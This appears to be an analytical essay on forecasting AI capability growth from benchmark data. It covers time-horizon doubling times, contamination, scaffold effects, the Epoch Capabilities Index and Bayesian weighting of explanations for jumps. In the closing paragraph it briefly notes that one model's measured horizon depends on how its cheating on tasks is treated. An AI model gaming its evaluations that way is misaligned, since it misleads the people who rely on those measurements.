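A forecaster who misjudges the cause of a jump can misestimate today's ability (a level error), its growth rate (a slope error), or both. A level error alone shifts the forecast date by the same number of days however distant the target is, while a slope error shifts it further with every doubling still to come.

### One jump, three dates

Suppose a system has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and the true doubling time for horizons is 180 days. A forecaster wants to know when horizons will reach 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work.

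After 365 days, the horizon has doubled 365/180 = 2.03 times, so its true value is 60 × 2^2.03 = 245 minutes. But another cause has raised the measurement by a factor of 1.5, and the evaluators publish 367 minutes. If H is the current horizon, D the doubling time and T the target, the remaining wait is

days to target = D × log₂(T/H)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still needed. The forecaster can treat the factor of 1.5 as an artefact, as a lasting one-off gain, or as a sign of faster growth. In the last case, the rise from 60 to 367 minutes is 2.61 doublings in 365 days, or one every 140 days (139.7 before rounding).

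| Reading of the factor of 1.5 | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Days to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact, such as contamination | 245 min | 5.35 | 180 days | 963 |
| Lasting one-off gain, such as a better general scaffold | 367 min | 4.77 | 180 days | 858 |
| Faster growth | 367 min | 4.77 | 140 days | 666 |

If the factor is an artefact and the forecaster takes it for a lasting gain, the date comes out 105 days too early, which is log₂ 1.5 × 180. A forecaster who takes it for faster growth is 297 days too early. Of those, 105 come from starting too high, and the other 192 from a doubling time that is 40 days too short across 4.77 doublings. With other targets, the level error stays the same and the slope error does not:

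| Target | Artefact | One-off gain | Faster growth | Level error | Added slope error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 min | 365 days | 260 days | 202 days | 105 days | 58 days |
| 10,000 min | 963 days | 858 days | 666 days | 105 days | 192 days |
| 100,000 min | 1,561 days | 1,456 days | 1,130 days | 105 days | 326 days |

The slope error is this large because the forecaster has only one year of data. With five years of data, a last point that is 1.5 times too high would shorten the estimated doubling time only from 180 to 170 days, even if the forecaster used just the first and last points. The slope error would add 47 days to the forecast error for the 10,000-minute target, instead of 192.

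New models will eventually show which reading is right, but slowly. After another 180 days, the horizon should be 490 minutes if the factor was an artefact and evaluators have removed it, 734 if the gain was a one-off, and 897 if growth is faster. METR's estimates can be off by a factor of about two, so one new model can't distinguish 734 from 897. Those two predictions would not differ by a factor of two until 624 days after the jump. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a sensible approach, which was to update only slightly when Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat expectations, because some models will always be large jumps, and to update more when Opus 4.6 beat them too.

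### Which gains last and which recur

The three dates correspond to a gain that vanishes, one that persists and one that recurs. If something added another factor of 1.5 every year, 666 days would be the right forecast. A forecaster therefore has to judge both whether a gain is genuine and whether it will happen again.

| Cause of the gain | On new tasks | In later systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Persists | Recurs while developers keep improving training |
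| General scaffold | Persists | Recurs only if builders keep finding improvements |
| Task-specific scaffold | Vanishes | Persists on the same benchmark |
| Inference budget | Persists while someone pays for it | Recurs only if budgets keep growing or tokens get cheaper |
| Contamination | Mostly vanishes | Persists on the same benchmark, and can grow |
| Targeted training | Persists on similar work, partly elsewhere | Recurs while developers keep paying for it |

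Gains from spending more per task run out soonest. Suppose the factor of 1.5 came from spending $10 per task instead of $1. If each further factor of 1.5 also takes ten times the money, three more would raise the cost to $10,000 per task. Hiring a person would then be cheaper for many tasks.

Even real capability gains may recur only for a while. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast pace since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers can quickly multiply a small budget, but not one that already makes up most of the total. A forecaster who accepts this argument should use the fast doubling time for the next few doublings and a slower one after that.

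The entry for contamination says "mostly" because of *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), which compared models trained with and without leaked test items. On school arithmetic, both kinds scored about the same right after pretraining, as if later data had masked the leak's effect. The gap opened after fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, so a clean result for a base model doesn't guarantee one for the finished product. The results also suggest that reinforcement learning can use some of the leaked material to improve performance on related tests, and that part of the gain would last.

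### Contamination that grows with each training cutoff

An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor does not change the growth rate. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate software development, applied this reasoning to surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The group thinks staff probably overestimate the speedup, but that this bias would distort the trend only if it had grown.

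A constant bias leaves measured growth unchanged only if it multiplies the quantity whose growth the forecaster measures. The AI Futures Project tracks the speedup minus one, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff overstated the speedup itself by 20% both times, the true speedups would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the speedup minus one would have risen 56-fold, so the constant bias would hide much of the growth.

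Contamination probably grows over time, because a benchmark's items stay the same while people copy and discuss them online, and each new model has a later training cutoff. *AlgoBench* (2026) compares scores on published programming problems with scores on altered versions. The gap was 38.2 points for problems from 2020 and 23.1 points for those from 2024. The altered problems may be harder, so the gaps are not estimates of contamination. But the larger gap for older problems is what one would expect if they had leaked more widely.

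Leaks can also spread from one training set to another. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traced the ancestry of public datasets and found benchmark items in several of them. Developers use such datasets as high-quality starting material for new ones and may unknowingly pass on the test items.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared two successive models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. An automatic judge looked for cases where the model stated a rule from the hidden tests that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had seen during the task. It flagged possible cases on 1 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3 and on 9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For example, when asked to list its instructions for a harmony exercise, K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention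 none. A musician might guess some of these ranges, and the comparison doesn't show how many points the knowledge added. If it added any, the bias in the scores grew between the two models.

In the worked example, suppose contamination adds another factor of 1.5 every year. The published horizon then doubles every 140 days and reaches 10,000 minutes on schedule after 666 days. The true horizon on that day is about 3,200 minutes. The forecaster would see no break in the published trend, because the error grows at a steady rate.

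This can't continue indefinitely on one benchmark. Once most items have leaked, the share of seen items can't rise much further, and the inflation shrinks as models get better at unseen items. Esposito and Zhang also argue that easy items leak more often than hard ones, which would limit the inflation further because strong models solve easy items anyway.

### The apparent slowdown on a clean benchmark

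When evaluators replace a contaminated benchmark with a clean one, the accumulated inflation disappears all at once. Suppose they do this 180 days after publishing the figure of 367 minutes, and the clean test correctly measures the horizon at 490 minutes. A forecaster who compares the two figures will calculate only 0.42 doublings in 180 days, or one every 432 days. Progress seems to have slowed to a third of its former pace, although the true doubling time was 180 days throughout. At 432 days per doubling, the forecaster will estimate that the target is 1,878 days away instead of 783, so correcting the benchmark has made the forecast worse.

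*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* illustrates how large such a drop can be. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 familiar coding tasks, but only 68.0% after researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. If evaluators replaced the original tasks with the modified ones and the next model scored 76%, the record would seem to have fallen about 8 points from 83.8%, even though the best score on the modified tasks had risen 8 points from 68.0%. Some of the drop may be due to targeted training or harder tasks rather than contamination, but the remedy is the same as for METR's change of tasks, which is to join the two series only at models tested on both.

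### From prompt to model

When OpenAI built step-by-step reasoning into o1, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting persisted, but it stopped being a scaffold gain.

Suppose the factor of 1.5 in the worked example comes from such a technique, and the next model, 180 days later, has it built in. With the best available scaffold, the horizon goes from 367 to 734 minutes, one doubling in 180 days. In a fixed scaffold without the technique, it goes from 245 to 734 minutes, which looks like one doubling every 114 days. The model did gain an ability it lacked before, but a forecaster who extrapolates the 114-day rate assumes that this one-time transfer from scaffold to model will keep recurring. A forecaster who measures the new model in the plain scaffold and then applies the old scaffold bonus counts the factor of 1.5 twice and gets 1,100 minutes instead of 734.

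A technique may also improve scores more once developers can train models to use it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year, and every model that raised the frontier after that point was a reasoning model. This suggests that a one-off gain from prompting became a source of continuing gains through training.

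The evidence for a lasting change in slope is weaker. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. That break came several months before o1-preview, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. Their detection method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

### Hidden capability and dismissed gains

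A poor scaffold can hide a model's capability, so that fixing the scaffold later looks like a jump in capability. If the true time horizon is 245 minutes and a poor scaffold divides it by 1.5, evaluators will publish 163 minutes. The doubling time then appears to be 253 days, and the forecaster expects to wait 1,500 days for the target instead of 963. Six months later someone fixes the scaffold, and the measured horizon triples to 490 minutes. The doubling time since the last measurement now appears to be 114 days, which puts the target 494 days away. Counted from the first measurement, the forecast has moved from day 1,500, which was too late, to day 674, which is too early. GPT-5.6 Sol's low first score on ARC-AGI-3 could have misled forecasters in this way. Running the old model in the repaired scaffold prevents both errors.

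Dismissing a real gain as contamination causes as large a forecast error as accepting a false one. If the factor of 1.5 is a lasting gain, a forecaster who removes it predicts 963 days instead of the correct 858. If it is the start of faster growth, the correct figure is 666 days and the forecast is 297 days too late.

This mistake is easy to make when a leak has been proven. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested base models by letting them continue writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test items word for word, including 80.1% of GSM8K with the answers. The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models.

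This penalty is much too harsh as an estimate of ability, because it assumes that the model could solve none of the leaked items unaided. On GSM8K, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of items that did not leak, so the model solved about 86% of them. If both groups of items are equally hard, the leak added around 5 points, far fewer than the 74 that the penalty removes. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the same calculation gives an inflation of about 1 point, although 85.4% of the items leaked. The true inflation may be larger, since the test counts only items that the model recites in full and may miss others that were in the training data. Even so, a forecaster who used the 17.2% would mostly be discounting real ability.

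### How often experts have underestimated progress

Forecasters' records show that expecting too little is a real danger. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) predicted AI results among many other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability they assigned to what then happened:

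| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In the benchmark rows, people underestimated scores, which is not quite the same as underestimating capability. Contamination and practice could account for part of the surprise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice explained newer models' lead on MMLU at equal compute. The Olympiad result is harder to explain this way because the Olympiad's organisers choose new problems every year.

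In a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the post, the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four previous leaders had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts were still wrong about the published score, but solving five of 15 problems is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

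A third survey collected forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-2026 forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

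The experts' forecast implies about 1.2 doublings in the 255 days from the start of the survey, or one every 216 days. That is close to METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days) and much longer than its doubling time since 2023 (131 days). If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast looks like what one would get by treating the recent acceleration as temporary.

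Not all the evidence supports this. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores in the same survey. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes software forecasts for 2026 that looked much too conservative within weeks. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

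So there is no fixed correction. But in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend across all resolved subjects combined. Anyone who wants to discount a jump and forecast below the trend should therefore have specific evidence from the checks, not just a feeling that the score looks too good.

### The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update

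Measurement changes affect published forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a developer would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The first reason Kokotajlo and Lifland give is the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1. They also added newly tested models. They cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) because of METR's faster new trend, the new models' results and further analysis of existing data. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one.

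We can't tell from the update how much of the change came from the new METR version, but we can estimate the size of the effect. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to the worked example's 10,000 minutes takes roughly five doublings. Five doublings take 825 days at a doubling time of 165 days and 655 days at 131 days, a difference of 170 days. The revision also raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11%, but that moves the forecast date only about 19 days earlier.

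The revision alone moves METR's trend from 165 to 131 days (5.4 to 4.3 months), nearly as much as the two forecasters shifted theirs. That may be a coincidence, since they had other reasons. A 170-day shift would be about a third of the year and a half by which Kokotajlo moved his median. This comparison is rough because an Automated Coder needs more than five further doublings, and the project's model allows later ones to go faster. By comparison, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each.

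The 170 days come from a change of test, so they are not evidence that AI progress sped up in early 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland remarked that agentic coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Evidence for that has to come from the new models and what people were doing with them.

The new doubling time is uncertain. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, a spread of 270 days over five doublings. METR also measured how long people take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's note on the limits of the method includes a warning from a colleague of the writer that if those estimates are systematically off, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. Overestimating the length of long tasks by a factor of 1.5 while getting short ones right would have roughly the same effect as the artefact in the worked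 example, because only recent models' horizons depend on the long tasks.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is some reassurance that the April dates were not just a product of METR's revision. But the revenue method is not fully independent, because it predicts revenue from a capability index built on benchmarks. The forecasters also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views.

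### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Some forecasts start from computing power instead of extrapolating a score. They need to know how fast algorithms improve, which researchers usually define as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Since they measure capability with benchmarks, any inflation in the scores carries over. Ho and colleagues use the equation

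C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the gain from more compute, and b the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Their central estimates are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give a factor of exp(Δb/k) = exp(1.77), or about 6. If a third of the rise in b came from contamination and targeted training, the factor without that third would be exp(1.18), or about 3.2, so removing a third of the trend nearly halves the estimate. Only inflation that grows from year to year has this effect, because inflation that is the same for all models cancels out of Δb.

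Ho and colleagues reduce the problem by combining many benchmarks and leaving out systems tuned heavily for one of them, but they acknowledge that their scale inherits the flaws of its sources. Uncertainty about k is a bigger problem. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the resulting estimates of efficiency gains range from 1 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that estimates can also err in the other direction, coming out too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute.

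Higher estimates are open to the same doubt. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. One version of the analysis puts this at a factor of 16, and its author expects about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that the analysis overestimates progress, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models for benchmarks. He also mentioned growing contamination, though he thought it probably mattered little, and he still considered a factor of 3 too low.

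This is another error in the forecast's slope. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and the target needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of 5.9 a year, the target is 2.2 years away. If it improves by a factor of 3.2, the target is 2.7 years away. This half-year gap would double if the target needed a million times today's effective compute.

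## Building a forecast from the checks

To get a date from the checks, a forecaster first has to choose which series of scores to extrapolate, because a jump in one series may not appear in another. The forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give each explanation of the latest jump.

### Choosing the series

A series can use one fixed scaffold or the best available one, public or held-out items, and one benchmark or many. The right combination depends on the question:

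| Question | Series that suits it |
|---|---|
| What will the best systems be able to do? | Best available scaffold on held-out items, with costs |
| Are models improving faster than before? | One scaffold and budget throughout, on held-out items |
| What score will appear on a leaderboard? | That leaderboard's own scores, contamination included |
| How fast is AI improving in general? | An index of many benchmarks |
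| When will AI do a particular kind of work? | Benchmarks close to that work, with a check on real examples |

The ideal series often doesn't exist or is too short. Held-out sets tend to be small, and a score of 50% on the 20 held-out problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier has a standard error of 11 points. A forecaster can compromise by taking the slope from a long public series and today's level from held-out items. This works if contamination has inflated all the public scores about equally, but the slope will be too steep if the inflation has been growing.

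Single benchmarks also saturate too quickly to show long trends, so forecasters need a way to join benchmarks of different difficulty.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) goes from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML (slope 0.08), a set of unusual machine learning problems, it goes only from 39% to 59%.

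Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together from the scores, because nobody can observe either directly. This is possible because many models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on benchmark X, model C scores 50% on benchmark Y, and model B scores 90% on X and 50% on Y. If both slopes are 1, Y is 2.2 logits harder than X, so C must be 2.2 logits more capable than A, even though A and C never took the same test.

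Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each model. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values are relative to those two. The fit does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

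### What the index filters out and what it lets through

Suppose a model with a true index value of 145 takes ten benchmarks like ARC-AGI, and one of them has leaked. Its expected score on each is 48%, but the leak raises one score to 72%, the expected score for a model at 150. Fitting a single index value to all ten scores gives an estimate about half a point too high. Epoch AI finds that the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so half a point is about 13 days of progress.

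The protection is weaker if the leaked benchmark has a steep slope. If all benchmarks are equally noisy, a benchmark's influence on the estimate near a score of 50% is proportional to the square of its slope. If the other nine benchmarks were like WeirdML, the same leak would raise the estimate by about 2 points, or eight weeks of progress. A leak also affects new models with few published scores more, since Epoch AI requires only four scores between 10% and 90%. But the current method estimates the noise in each benchmark separately, so a benchmark with erratic scores gets less weight.

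A leak that helps every model equally on one benchmark does even less harm, because the fit underestimates the benchmark's difficulty but barely changes the models' estimated capabilities.

The index offers no such protection if all ten benchmarks have leaked to the new model. The model then scores 72% on every one, just as a model whose true value is 150 would. The index rises by the full 5 points, or about 130 days of progress, and the equation fits the scores perfectly. The same is true of a scaffold or training method that raises scores on many benchmarks at once. A good fit therefore shows that a model's scores are consistent with one another, but not that capability raised them.

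Ho and colleagues left out systems tuned for one benchmark, but the scores they took from outside sources generally came from different scaffolds. When a model had several scores under different settings, they used the highest. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for benchmarks, which would make the index too high for some models. It also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of developers publishing only their best results.

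### Developers' strengths

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Among 15 benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category were no more closely correlated than those in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after removing this common factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. A general component accounts for about half the variation. Models score high on a much weaker component, of borderline statistical significance, when they are strong at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

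The post offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics.

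In a deep world, a rise in the index is good evidence that models will also do better at work that no benchmark covers, but in a contingent world they will improve at such work only if developers make the effort.

Strengths of this kind can also look like contamination. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value predicts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. If a developer's models have beaten the prediction on a benchmark for several generations, a similar excess in the newest model needs no new explanation, though targeted training could still have caused the pattern originally.

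For a forecast about coding, a general index may therefore be the wrong series. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions for software engineering and mathematics. These keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate capability only from scores in that field. Because each version uses fewer benchmarks, a single leak can distort it more.

### Testing for an acceleration

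If a forecaster suspects that growth has sped up, an index gives a longer record to test than any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data in which capability began to grow twice as fast on a known date. They fitted two straight lines joined at a break, estimated the date of the break from the data, and counted an acceleration if the later line was at least twice as steep as the earlier one.

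With moderate noise, the method detected the change two to three months after it began. The delay depended far more on the amount of noise than on the size of the acceleration. The method raised false alarms 14% to 54% of the time, depending on the noise and the length of the record. In real data, it found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a test closer to what forecasters do. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML. They measured how well each curve predicted the following six months, and repeated this as they added newer models. On all but WeirdML, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times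 as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and the researchers suggest that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

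The other measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can grade answers automatically and have trained models heavily. The acceleration is well supported in those fields, but this evidence doesn't show that it extends to work that is harder to grade. Several measures that accelerate together are also not fully independent evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls the index's 90% acceleration in April 2024 consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Heavier training on coding tasks would raise both, whether or not it made models better at anything else.

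### Predicting one benchmark from others

A forecaster can also use the index to check a surprising score. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. If a model's other results imply a score of 60% but it gets 80%, the extra 20 points need an explanation specific to that benchmark, such as a leak, a tuned scaffold or an area where the developer's models are usually strong. This is a broader version of the comparison with a sibling benchmark.

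The same approach works for time horizons, which take METR a long time to measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, and kept the rest to check the predictions. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Fits that used a single benchmark had a median R² of 0.62, and the one that used SWE-bench Verified was less accurate than predicting the average horizon for every model.

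According to Epoch AI's FAQ, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Starting from GPT-5, with 150 points and a horizon of 214 minutes, that rule gives these predictions:

| Model | Index value | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 69 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 142 minutes | 121 minutes |
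| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 213 minutes | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 5.6 hours | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 7.1 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 16.5 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |

All the predictions are within a factor of 1.7 of METR's estimates, which could be off by a factor of two. The last three models came out after Epoch AI launched the index, so the rule did not depend on them. In early 2026, a forecaster with these values would have expected a horizon of about 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and would have had reason to doubt that 12 hours marked a new trend.

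The table uses recent index values, however. At launch, a forecaster has only a few scores, many of them chosen by the developer, and one unusual result can shift the prediction a lot. The rule also doesn't account for developers' particular strengths. Claude Opus 4.5 has the same index value as GPT-5 but a horizon 1.5 times as long, which could be due to Claude's strength in agentic coding or to measurement error. And if targeted training has raised scores on coding benchmarks generally, it will have raised both the prediction and METR's measurement, so agreement between them can't rule out targeted training.

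### Forecasts at two levels of elicitation

Few published forecasts state how much elicitation they assume, but those Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 do. They first compared six methods on the past results of 38 models. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they predicted a model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, and then predicted the score from that rating. Another two-step method did slightly better, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models.

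They then made two forecasts for each of two agent benchmarks. The low-elicitation forecast used only models tested in their own simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation one added the best results from public leaderboards:

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | March 2026 |
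| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Low | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | High | 66% | December 2026 |

Going by the dates, better scaffolds and larger budgets gained 22 months on SWE-bench Verified but only six on Cybench, where Pimpale and colleagues thought developers had put much less effort into elicitation.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out somewhat higher than the best published score in OpenAI's February 2026 audit, which was 80.9%. One likely reason is that the method assumed scores could reach 100%, while the flawed tasks OpenAI found limit a solver without inside knowledge to around 84%.

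The low forecast was probably too low. METR later used results from Epoch AI's tests, which ran all models in one scaffold on 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 63 of the 95 (66%). Epoch's tests used a different scaffold from Pimpale and colleagues, but it seems to have been about as helpful. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32% of the tasks in Epoch's tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly a later version, solved about 33% in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold.

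If the two scaffolds are comparable, the gap between low and high elicitation shrank to about 15 points instead of staying near the forecast 33. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative. Scaffold techniques often become part of later models, so a forecaster who adds a scaffold bonus to a fixed-scaffold trend to predict the frontier should shrink the bonus over time.

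### Weighting the explanations

The checks usually leave more than one explanation for a jump. In the earlier worked example, the measured time horizon was 1.5 times the value predicted from the old trend. The horizon would reach the 10,000-minute target in 666 days if growth had sped up, 858 days if a better scaffold had caused a one-off gain, and 963 days if the excess was an artefact.

Suppose the forecaster gives these explanations weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted mean is

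0.3 × 666 + 0.5 × 858 + 0.2 × 963 = 821 days

Now someone runs the old model in the new scaffold, and its horizon also rises by a factor of 1.5. This is what one would expect if the scaffold caused the jump, so the forecaster puts the probability of such a result at 0.8 under that explanation and at 0.1 under each of the others. Bayes' rule says to multiply each weight by the probability of the result and then divide by the total, which here is 0.45:

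| Explanation | Days to target | Old weight | Probability of the result | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 666 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| One-off scaffold gain | 858 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Artefact | 963 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The test moved the mean by only 29 days, to 850, but it reduced the standard deviation across the explanations from 109 days to 54. The change in the mean therefore understates how useful the test was.

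It is useful to report the spread as well as the mean, because none of the explanations predicts the mean of 821 days, and people who have to prepare for the event usually care most about the early dates. If a safeguard takes 700 days to build, the chance that it will come too late is 30% before the test and 7% after it. In both cases, the mean alone would suggest that there is plenty of time.

The true spread is wider still, because the doubling time is uncertain under every explanation. If the 858-day forecast had the same proportional uncertainty as METR's 131-day doubling time, it would range from about 700 to 1,055 days. After the test, uncertainty about the doubling time matters more than the remaining doubt about what caused the jump.

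The probabilities in the table are judgments, and they depend on what each explanation includes. A scaffold that contains knowledge of the benchmark would also help the old model, but the gain would disappear on other tasks. If the forecaster counts this as an artefact and raises the probability of the result given an artefact to 0.5, the artefact explanation has a weight of 0.19 and the mean becomes 867 days. Testing the scaffold on a different benchmark would help to distinguish a benchmark-specific gain from a general one.

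If a second old model from the same developer gains as much, that result should count for much less than the first. The two models probably share much of their training, so the second gain was to be expected after the first. Multiplying by the same probabilities again would count the same evidence twice and raise the weight on the scaffold to 98%.

Several explanations can be partly true at once. If the scaffold and faster growth each contributed a factor of 1.22, for a combined factor of 1.5, the doubling time would be 157 days and the wait 750 days. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a faster trend suggests that such mixtures deserve some weight.

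### Wording the question

A forecast also needs a question whose answer doesn't depend on a choice the forecaster never considered. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the question "Will an AI system score 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" had two defensible answers, because the model scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's scaffolds and 99.9% in the other. The treatment of cheating can also change the answer. If the question were whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon exceeds 24 hours, it would resolve as no under METR's standard method, which gives 11.3 hours, but as yes under either alternative treatment of cheating.

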